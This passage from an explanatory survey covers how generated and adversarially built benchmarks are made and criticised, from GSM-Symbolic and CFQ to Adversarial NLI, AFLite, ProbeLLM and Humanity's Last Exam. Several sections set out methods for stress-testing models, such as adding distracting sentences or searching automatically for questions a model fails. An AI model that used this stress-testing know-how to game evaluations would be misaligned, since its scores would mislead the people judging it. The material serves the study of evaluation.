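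### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues wrote templates like this for 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 versions of each. They set a range for every number and added conditions, such as divisibility when the answer had to be a whole number. Automated checks confirmed that the original numbers met these conditions and gave the original answer. The researchers also read ten versions of each problem and re-examined any question that fewer than two models had solved.

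Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 language models, and 21 of them did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of new questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the best and worst sets were about 15 percentage points apart. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

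According to an analysis in ICLR Blogposts, however, chance alone would produce this much variation. If a model has probability p of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100). For Phi-3.5-mini, which averaged 82.1%, this is 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 17 points. The same analysis found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, while one did significantly better. The other 21 may also have become less accurate, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a drop of a few points in a single model. A comparison of one model from each of seven families gave weak evidence of a general drop.

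The new questions may also have been harder. In the published template for the toy problem, the total ranged from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it could not have produced the original problem, which had 62 toys and 14 balls. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic errors. Based on a separate addition test, the analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with the smaller ranges in the table. The difference is 4.5 points, compared with the model's total drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. However, this was only one template, and for Meta's Llama-3-8B the ranges made less than a point of difference.

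Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined the full set of questions. They reran 20 of the models and used a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. The drop was significant for eight models. The whole numbers in the generated questions were also larger overall than those in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in their range.

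To measure the effect, they gave each question a number load,

γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

summed over the whole numbers n written as digits in its text. The original toy problem has a load of about 5.1. A version with 60 blocks, 50 animals, 40 rings and a total of 290 has a load of about 7.5. After the researchers adjusted for this load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When they had the models write Python code and let a computer do the sums, number size stopped having a significant effect. For two of the eight, though, they found no better explanation than the one Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed, that the models were repeating patterns from training.

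Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy with GSM-NoOp, a variant that adds an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but two of the models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by as much as 65%, and a post in ICLR Blogposts confirmed that all these drops were significant.

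*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions the interpretation of this result. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the NoOp questions, so a language model wrote 945 new ones in the same style. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed accuracy drops similar to the original ones. A second language model, GPT-5.5, checked whether the remark added to each question was truly irrelevant, and accepted only 117 questions. It rejected, for example, a mention of last month's sale price, which a reasonable reader might use in the calculation. On the accepted questions, accuracy fell by no more than two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

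GPT-4o was also in the 2024 study, so newer models cannot be the whole reason for the change. When another language model checked the remarks, it accepted 36% instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. The filter may have kept the easiest remarks as well as the clearest ones, and nobody can compare them with Apple's originals. But the result shows that a program or model can produce thousands of questions whose official answer is open to dispute, and that a low score on them can look like a failure to reason.

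### ConceptARC at Scale

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method for solving it the same. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf and colleagues also generate the rules, for coloured-grid tasks like those in ConceptARC.

Each task combines a layout, a selector and an action. The layout describes the input, such as a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells around it. The selector picks some of the objects, such as those inside the rectangle. The action changes them, perhaps by colouring them green. This combination makes a task about "inside and outside". If the builder swaps in a selector that picks objects above a reference object, the same layout and action make a task about "above and below".

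The concept limits which components can go together. It mainly restricts the selector for concepts such as "inside and outside", and the action for concepts such as "extend to boundary". Components must also be compatible with each other, so a selector for objects in a container works only with a layout that has a container. Without these limits, many random combinations would be impossible or unrelated to the concept.

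A finished task is a program that can produce any number of grids following the same rule. Mondorf and colleagues used these programs to give each task three demonstrations and ten test inputs, compared with three test inputs per task in ConceptARC. They made 100 tasks for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, a total of 1,600. They also rebuilt every original ConceptARC task from their components and confirmed that each one produced the original outputs.

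People reviewed all 1,600 tasks and found that in 6.2% of them, about 100, the rule was inconsistent or the demonstrations allowed more than one rule. The researchers corrected these, and a second reviewer then found faults in only four tasks. A reviewer who did not know the intended concepts identified the right one for 96.75% of the tasks. Much of the evidence that the benchmark measures what it should comes from these checks, which people had to do because the generator could not.

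The table gives accuracy on the new tasks and on the original ConceptARC for some of the models they tested.

| Model | New tasks | Original ConceptARC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 63.5% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 58.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 32.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 28.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 10.5% | 25.6% |

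These are all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers chose them so that others could reproduce the results, and left out the strongest commercial systems. The 63.5% therefore understates what the best current AI can do.

Using ten test inputs per task shows how consistently a model solves each task, which an average score does not. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten inputs for 93% of tasks, but all ten for only 23%. If it had solved either all or none of the inputs in each task, both figures would equal its average of 63.5%. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each input, it would solve all ten in about 1% of tasks and at least one in nearly all. The actual figures fall between these two cases, so the model was reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on many others. On those, it may have found rules that were only partly right, or made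 mistakes while writing out the grids.

Faulty test inputs could also lower the share of tasks on which a model solves all ten inputs. To check this, Mondorf and colleagues counted the tasks for which every test input had been solved by at least one model. These made up 69% of the total, so impossible inputs cannot explain most of Qwen3.5-27B's failures to solve all ten. For the other 31%, the evidence that the inputs are solvable comes from the human reviewers.

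Models may have scored lower on the new tasks because they had trained on the original ones. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new tasks to be no harder, based on their own review, and consider contamination a possible explanation. The way the program presents the answer may also explain part of the drop on "count", where Qwen3.5-27B fell from 91% to 33%. Most of the original counting tasks show the result as separate bars, while the new ones draw coloured bars or stripes over the input grid. The models ranked similarly on both sets, and contamination in only some of them would probably have changed the ranking.

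### Holding back combinations

A generator can also record which parts went into each item, so a builder can keep certain combinations out of the training set. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues did this in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) with CFQ, a collection of 239,357 generated questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The task is to translate each question into a formal database query.

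"Measuring Compositional Generalization" calls the basic parts of a question atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every name, verb and question form in the test also appears in training, but in different combinations. A system that has learned what the parts mean should be able to answer both test questions.

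In CFQ, the atoms are the 443 rules of the generating program, and the compounds are combinations of rules. To measure how much two sets differ, the researchers used

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of atom or compound k in the training and test sets. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, so that differences in frequency matter. For compounds it is 0.1, which gives more weight to whether a compound appears in training at all. A compound that makes up 1% of the training set contributes a factor of 0.01^0.1 ≈ 0.63, while an absent one contributes 0.

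A search procedure then assigned questions to the two sets to maximize D for compounds while keeping D for atoms at or below 0.02. D for compounds reached about 0.7. The researchers trained three types of neural network on about 96,000 questions and tested them on about 12,000.

| Network | Random split | Held-back combinations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% |
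| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

Accuracy on the random split barely showed this weakness. Accuracy fell steadily as the compounds in the two sets became more different. This difference explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in question or query length explained only 11% to 22%. On one split, the networks' most common mistake was to leave out part of the query, such as the condition that a film producer had to be female.

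These networks had learned only from CFQ's training questions. In 2022, *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, by Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, reported an average of 95% on the same splits with a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The model broke each question into simpler ones and solved them in order, using examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions. The earlier result therefore does not show a permanent limit of neural networks.

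The 95% also shows less than it would have for the earlier networks, because a language model may already have been trained on combinations that CFQ's training set leaves out, and because the researchers designed their prompts around the grammar of CFQ's questions. Set-difference coverage, the share of a test's combinations that are missing from training, likewise cannot be measured reliably when nobody knows exactly what the training data contain.

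### Game levels and unfamiliar players

Generators had an even larger effect on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers commonly trained and tested such agents on the same game levels. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) wrote a program that could generate unlimited levels of CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap was still visible at 16,000. Agents that played a new level in every game, about two million in all, did best.

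*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to 16 games, collectively called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In another experiment, the researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as older benchmarks did. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in a random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

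New levels test only what the generator varies. In CoinRun, the character always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. An agent that has learned to reach the right-hand edge gets the same score as one that has learned to find the coin, no matter how many new levels they are tested on. The same problem affects sets of games that share a style. For this reason, the organisers of a 2020 competition made four additional games for the final evaluation, as described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

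Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, varies its tests by changing the other players. An agent trains in a multiplayer game and then plays it on the same map, under the same rules, with agents it has not encountered before. These agents may share a resource or use it up, cooperate or take advantage. To describe this problem space, a builder would have to list the ways other players might behave, which is much harder than listing walls and obstacles.

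Most of these experiments used fairly small networks trained from scratch, so their results are of little use for judging today's agents, which build on large language models. But the approach has carried over to these agents. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a generator whose tasks are small machine-learning research projects. For example, an agent might have to invent a better training method for image classifiers. It can experiment on some datasets, and the evaluator then tests its method on others it has not seen.

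For a field of research with m replaceable parts of an algorithm, d datasets and b software variants, DiscoGen can produce

N = 6b(2^m − 1)(3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

tasks. The 6 comes from three ways of scoring and two starting points. At least one part must be open to change, which gives 2^m − 1 choices. Each dataset is for development, for testing or unused, and the last factor counts the arrangements with at least one dataset for development and one for testing. Four parts, five datasets and one variant already give 16,200 tasks. Many of these differ only in a single dataset, so the number is a poor guide to how many different research skills they test.

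### Faulty, revealing and repetitive items

A mistake in a generator can affect thousands of items, rather than the single item affected by a mistake in a hand-written question. Moffitt reports that nearly a third of the tasks in BARC, an earlier generator of ARC-style puzzles, had been shown to give incorrect results. Procgen's makers believed that more than 99% of the levels in each game could be completed, but did not guarantee it.

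Impossible items are especially misleading when difficulty increases with a parameter. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In one, pairs of people must cross a river by boat, with rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution. The test included such cases and counted failures on them against the models, so their reasoning seemed to collapse at that size. Running a solver on each case would have caught the error. Another safeguard is to build each item backwards from a solution, as the toy-problem generator does.

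Generated answer choices can reveal the answer. RAVEN, a set of figure puzzles, had this flaw because its program made each wrong choice by changing one attribute of the right one. Suppose the right answer is a large black square, and the wrong ones include a small black square, a large white square and a large black circle. Large, black and square are each the most common value, so a solver can pick the choice with all three. Some networks exceeded 90% accuracy this way without seeing the question.

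Testing a model on the choices alone exposes this flaw, which a random split could not. The builder can then remove the clue by making each attribute value equally common among the choices. Similarly, for each yes-or-no question in CFQ, Keysers and colleagues generated one version with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", then kept one at random so that the question's form would not reveal its answer.

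A generator can produce too narrow or too wide a range of examples. Moffitt describes a puzzle in which some rectangles have holes that the solver must colour yellow. A generator that produced only solid rectangles would be easier to write but would test a simpler rule. Moffitt therefore checked that each generator could reproduce all the original examples of its puzzle. RE-ARC, another ARC generator, deliberately varies features such as grid size and the number of boxes more than the originals do. Only 3.7% of the solution programs supplied with BARC worked on RE-ARC's examples, while all of them worked on Moffitt's, so whether those programs count as correct depends on which generator defines the task.

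Random parameters also tend to produce many items that are nearly the same. If results on two versions of a problem have a correlation of ρ, then k templates with m versions each provide about as much information as

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 100 templates, 50 versions and a correlation of 0.5, GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 questions would be worth about 196. More versions would make the score on those 100 problems more precise, but would reveal little about other kinds of problem.

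Builders can limit repetition by comparing items before they release them. Keysers and colleagues kept at most one set of names for each question pattern and selected questions to cover a wide variety of rule combinations. Mondorf and colleagues looked for pairs of tasks that appeared under different concepts but had the same rule. They ran each task's program on the other's input grids and treated the two as duplicates if all the outputs matched. They found five such pairs and replaced them.

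### When the generator becomes training material

A public generator can produce training data as easily as test data. Reasoning Gym, a library of more than 100 generators that Stojanovski and colleagues released in 2025, is meant for both. It covers subjects such as algebra, logic and games, and a program checks each answer, so developers can use the results directly as rewards in training. A model trained on thousands of its puzzles may solve unseen test items because it has learned how those generators work.

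Mondorf and colleagues measured how much extra generated data can help. They trained VARC, a small network with about 18 million parameters, on the three demonstrations of each of their 1,600 tasks, and it solved 17.6% of the test inputs. With 24 demonstrations per task, it solved 77.4%. A developer with access to the program behind a test can therefore raise a score substantially by generating more training data. VARC's higher score also exceeded that of every language model, but those models had seen only three demonstrations per task and had no training on these tasks, so the comparison does not show that VARC reasons better.

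Using new random numbers for each test prevents a model from memorising individual items, but the model can still learn patterns that the generator repeats. For example, Brown and colleagues trained a video model on separate questions made with the same templates as VSI-Bench's, and it learned the benchmark's answer patterns. Holding back a whole type of task offers more protection, and the Procgen competition did this with four additional games.

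Developers can train on DiscoGen's tasks, but Goldie and colleagues reserve a small fixed group, DiscoBench, for evaluation and ask developers not to optimise their agents on it. They acknowledge that DiscoBench's tasks could still end up in a model's training data because the benchmark is public.

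## Test items chosen because a model fails them

A generator varies only what its programmer decided to vary. In adversarial construction, researchers choose test items partly by whether a model gets them wrong. They call this model the target model, or the adversary.

Builders do this in three main ways. They alter existing items until a model fails, ask people to write new items while a model answers them live, or start with a large pool of items and discard the ones a model gets right. (Søgaard and colleagues' adversarial splits belong to none of these.)

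### Adding a distracting sentence

SQuAD is a set of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Answers are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many words an answer shares with the correct one. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that systems got such scores largely by looking for words from the question in the paragraph. To test this, they wrote a program that adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph. The sentence resembles the question but does not answer it. The program works in four steps:

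1. It changes important words in the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It turns the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Paid workers correct the grammar, and others remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

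The program then tries each approved sentence, up to five per question, on the system under test and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. If A is this procedure, the adversarial score of a system f on n questions is

Adv(f) = (1/n) Σ v(A(pᵢ, qᵢ, aᵢ, f), f),

where pᵢ is the paragraph, qᵢ the question, aᵢ the correct answer and v the F1 score. This is the usual average with each item replaced by an altered version. It is meaningful only if a person would still give the original answer.

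Across 16 published systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Part of this fall came from choosing whichever of several added sentences hurt each system most. When Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence at random, without querying the system, the average still fell to 46.6, a drop about three quarters as large.

People's score fell from 92.6 to 79.5 when the researchers counted the worst result over all the sentences, but only to 89.2 with one random sentence. The random sentence gives the fairer comparison, because when several groups answer the same question, one of them will occasionally make a mistake whatever the paragraph contains. On that measure, people lost about 3 points and the systems about 29.

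This is good evidence that the systems relied on matching words. But the method tests the same weakness each time, using paragraphs already in SQuAD, and adds no new subjects or kinds of question.

### One round of Adversarial NLI

People who write items from scratch can go further from the existing data. In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected newly written NLI items in three rounds. Each round went as follows.

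1. The researchers train a target model on existing data. In round 1 this was BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI, two large NLI datasets.
2. A paid writer receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement that fits the label but that the model might misjudge.
3. The model answers immediately, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times later. If it is wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed.
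4. Two other people label each statement that fooled the model, and a third breaks ties. The researchers discard the item if the checkers and the writer still disagree.
5. The confirmed failures supply the test set. Other items, including ones the model got right, go into the training set, and the researchers train a stronger model for the next round.

One passage described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand fighting, unlike ranged weapons. The writer was asked for a definitely incorrect statement and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model judged this statement correct. One checker agreed with the writer and another chose "neither", so a third checker broke the tie in the writer's favor.

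The test set also includes items from writers whose work never appears in the training set, which makes it harder for a model to score well by learning one writer's habits.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | Several copies of RoBERTa | Several copies of RoBERTa |
| Items collected | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
| Apparent model errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
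| Errors confirmed by other people | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of attempts | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |

The models became harder to fool. The confirmed error rate rose slightly in round 3, but this reflects new sources such as news and fiction, since the rate on Wikipedia passages fell further, to 6.9%.

BERT scored 91.3% on SNLI's own test set but 0% on the test set from round 1. The researchers chose the round 1 test items because BERT failed them, so any model used to select the items this way would have scored 0%, however good it was.

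*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public website where anyone could try to fool a model. The site covered NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. In the early rounds of the last three tasks, between 34% and 44% of the items were confirmed model errors.

Two results from Dynabench are relevant to coverage. In the sentiment task, writers who edited sentences from real reviews produced more varied language than writers who started with a blank page. In the hate speech task, the team retrained its model after each of four rounds, and the last version scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. The writers had evidently found weaknesses that weren't limited to their own items.

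### Filtering a pool

Filtering takes less work because the items already exist. Builders have used versions of it for SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019), two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an image classifier got wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes AFLite, a widely used filtering algorithm.

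AFLite first uses the target model to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the data, and has them predict the answers to items they have not seen. The predictability of item i is

p̃(i) = (correct predictions for i) / (all predictions for i).

AFLite removes items whose predictability reaches a chosen threshold, then repeats the process on the rest until few of them reach it. With a threshold of 0.75, it would remove an item that 60 of 64 classifiers got right but keep one that 30 of 64 got right.

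Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite to filter only test items and applied it to four language datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the target. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the items. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering against one of the strongest, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%.

### Items written by a language model

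A language model can also write the questions. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues' *ProbeLLM* (2026), one model starts from items in an existing benchmark, such as MMLU, and writes questions to test another model. The first model can search the web and run Python code to establish the correct answer, and it writes only questions whose answers can be checked.

The program has to divide a limited number of attempts between two strategies. In the broad strategy, it groups the questions asked so far, shows the writing model a typical question from each group and asks for a question on a different topic. In the local strategy, it makes small changes to an earlier question, such as swapping a name or date, to see whether a failure recurs.

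To choose which earlier question u to build on, the program scores each candidate v that branches from it by

p̂(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v)),

where p̂(v) is the share of new questions built on v that the target failed, N counts how often the program has built on a question, and β sets the reward for exploring. Suppose N(u) is 100 and β is 0.5. A branch with a 60% failure rate after 40 attempts scores 0.77, while one with a 25% failure rate after only four attempts scores 0.79. The program tries the less explored branch next, even though it has produced fewer failures so far.

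Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the tests the program created from MMLU questions, Grok 4.1 Fast failed 47% and Llama-3.1-8B failed 86%. The program searched for failures, so these figures are not error rates on MMLU's subjects. Each model also faced different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

The program's more useful product may be its descriptions of failure modes, meaning errors that share a cause, because a developer can act on a description more easily than on a list of wrong answers. The program groups failures by both the question and how the answer was wrong. A language model then describes each group, using typical failures and similar questions that the target answered correctly.

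*BenchBench* (2026) had several models design test items, including adversarial ones, and found that the resulting drop in strong models' accuracy varied considerably depending on the subject and on which model designed the items. According to the paper, a drop is most informative when the items are valid and still separate better models from worse ones.

### Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam

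Two recent benchmarks used model failures to screen questions, with very different results. In early 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge to which nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that an AI answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026).

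According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, contributors made about 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, and the final set included 2,500. The score at launch was 8.3%, which is low partly because of the screening, as BERT's 0% was, and is a poor estimate of how the models would have done on expert questions in general.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In Scale AI's ranking of 1 May 2026, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 46.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro with 44.3% and Meta's Muse Spark with 40.6%. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) says that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but not, by itself, the ability to do research. The organisers keep a private set of questions to check whether models have been fitted to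 the public ones.

Humanity's First Exam, Google's set of easy prompts, began with mistakes that people had posted on social media. Kelly and colleagues grouped these and other examples by 23 basic abilities and wrote new prompts for each ability. They ran each prompt four times on five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and required at least one error. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that ordinary people could do it, and that a failure would be surprising. 321 prompts passed. The published exam has 136 families, each with one such prompt and three variations, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

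The five best models scored 96% to 98% on prompts chosen for causing errors, partly because a prompt needed only one error in 20 tries to qualify. If all five screening models had a 97% chance of getting a prompt right, and their errors were independent, the prompt would still have about a 46% chance of qualifying. Some of the models tested in November were also newer than the screening, which took place in May and June 2026.

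The mild filter suits an exam meant to measure consistency. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% on the stricter measure, which requires success every time across a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

### Failing a model and covering the space

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Their main concern is coverage, because filtering can remove whole kinds of item that the task requires if the target model already handles them.

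The formula for average error makes this precise. If p_c is the share of the pool in cell c, and the target model a has an error rate of R_c(a) there and R(a) overall, then a test made only of the target's failures gives that cell a share of

q_c = p_c R_c(a) / R(a).

A cell has no items in the filtered test set if the target model makes no mistakes on it or if the original pool had no items from it, since filtering can't add items.

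Suppose a pool has 500 items on negation and 500 on numbers. Model A gets every negation item right but misses 100 of the number items. Keeping only the items Model A misses leaves a test of those 100 items. Model B gets every number item right but misses half of the negation items. On the full pool, A scores 90% and B scores 75%, but on the filtered test, A scores 0% and B scores 100%.

Choosing test items because a particular model fails them gives developers a reason to build models that differ from that model without being better. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could rank higher on such a test by avoiding the original model's training data, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

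This objection applies less to written items, because a writer can invent situations that no dataset contains. But writers also reuse tactics that make the model fail. Labelling the items by feature at least shows which features are missing. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled the development items from all three rounds of Adversarial NLI by hand, recording the kinds of inference each one required.

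The First Exam's coverage is uneven, with 13 families on following constraints, two on cause and effect and none on analogies. The screening may not be the only reason for this. Because the exam doesn't test analogies, a high score is no evidence that a model can handle them.

Mille and colleagues add that adversarial methods tend to mix up items that are rare in the data with items that lie outside its distribution. They prefer to sample more of the rare items, because fully adversarial ones can be arbitrary and unrealistic.

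Kiela and colleagues defend the adversarial approach by arguing that the worst case matters much more than the average one for systems in critical use. Bowman and Dahl accept a separate, statistical argument for hard items. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand items, while detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They would make tests harder through better design and more careful data collection, while keeping the test set representative.

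The two sides are partly discussing different uses of these test items. One confirmed failure proves that the weakness exists, however the item's writer found it. Ranking models by their scores on a set of such failures requires much more, including a set that doesn't favor some models over others.

### Unfairness to the target model and its relatives

Adversarial NLI's own results show the problem. The table compares BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on SNLI and MNLI. Random guessing would score about 33% on each of the three adversarial tests.

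| Model | SNLI | Round 1 (target: BERT) | Round 2 (target: RoBERTa) | Round 3 (target: RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa does better than BERT on ordinary items and far better on items written against BERT, but it does worse than BERT on items written against other copies of RoBERTa. The round 2 difference could be chance, but the round 3 difference is too large for that.

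Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in filtering. When they filtered a dataset against a model and then tested a separately trained version of that model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model was used for filtering. On MNLI and SNLI, filtering against strong models left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, where a few answers can change a rank. On two commonsense datasets, where the models scored lower before filtering, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

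The usual way to keep writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model is to use several target models. In rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues picked a copy of RoBERTa at random for each attempt. The target models still scored only about 20% on those rounds' tests, from which Nie and colleagues inferred that writers had found weaknesses common to that class of model. The result also means that using several copies of one design as targets does little to protect other models of that design from items that exploit its weaknesses.

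Dynabench's fourth round of NLI used two different model designs. Phang and colleagues also suggest filtering against a varied group of models, though this takes more computation. Kiela and colleagues concede that neither approach ensures fairness to models that do not exist yet. They can only hope that a group of good models makes mistakes similar to those of the next one.

### Wrong and disputed answers

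Selecting items that a model fails also selects errors in the answer key, because a model that gives the true answer to a mislabelled item appears to fail. Suppose 2% of 1,000 items are mislabelled and a model gives the true answer to 95% of items. It will miss about 49 of the 980 correctly labelled items and disagree with the key on about 19 of the 20 mislabelled ones, so 28% of its apparent failures are labelling errors. If the model improves to 99%, that share rises to 67%.

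The Adversarial NLI table above supports the same conclusion. Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1, but only about half in rounds 2 and 3, when the models were better.

Some items have no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would say no, but some officials have argued otherwise. In SNLI and MNLI, five people labelled each test item, and the item was kept if at least three agreed. Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the target model, the lower the average agreement on the items left after filtering. They could not tell how many of these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Adding more target models would not help, since the trend appeared with all of them.

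Human checking helps most when done after selection. In the example of the 99% model, catching nine in ten of the wrong labels would cut the share of mislabeled items from 67% to about 17%, which is still high. Builders can drop disputed items, accept several answers to them, or ask models to predict how people's answers divide.

Expert questions are especially hard to check. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong, according to an earlier version of the entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. If this estimate is right, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 70% on those questions. The exam's team reproduced part of FutureHouse's result and later launched HLE-Rolling, a version it regularly corrects and extends.

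### Ageing, repeated rounds and mixed tests

An adversarial test depends on the models available when it was built. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.3% to over 46% in little more than a year. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, reports that models improved markedly on the First Exam within six months, and invites the public to submit new questions that models still get wrong.

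Repeated rounds keep a test difficult, but they make scores harder to compare over time because models tested in different years face different items. If writers concentrate on the latest model's weak points, developers may fix those and let old faults return. Kiela and colleagues recommend also testing models on every earlier round.

Cost is another limit. An Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for SNLI and MNLI, and the price rises as models become harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues argue that the items may be worth the extra cost if they remain useful for longer.

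They also advise combining adversarial items with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources. In earlier question-answering work, models trained only on adversarial items did worse on ordinary questions, while models trained on both kinds did well on both. A test with only adversarial items would not have shown this decline. Separate scores for the two kinds are easier to interpret than a combined average, which depends on the proportion of each.

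Bowman and Dahl propose a different combination, with an ordinary benchmark for everyday comparisons and occasional adversarial competitions. In a competition, writers try to fool each of several systems, and each system is scored by how hard it was to find valid failures, so no system is tested on items built from another's mistakes. Nie and colleagues measure this difficulty by counting the attempts and minutes per confirmed error. Such counts allow a fair comparison only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult for every system.

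## Automated search for a model's worst cases

The people who wrote items for Adversarial NLI needed about five minutes to find each confirmed error in a strong model. A computer can search much faster if a generator supplies the items and their answers. The search program tries some of the generator's parameter settings, measures the model's error on each item, and uses the results to choose the next settings.

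*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) cites several earlier searches of this kind. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues exposed failures in image classifiers by changing the pose of familiar objects. Later work, including 3DB (2022), a framework for debugging vision models, also varied features such as lighting and object placement.

### Worst-case error and solvable items

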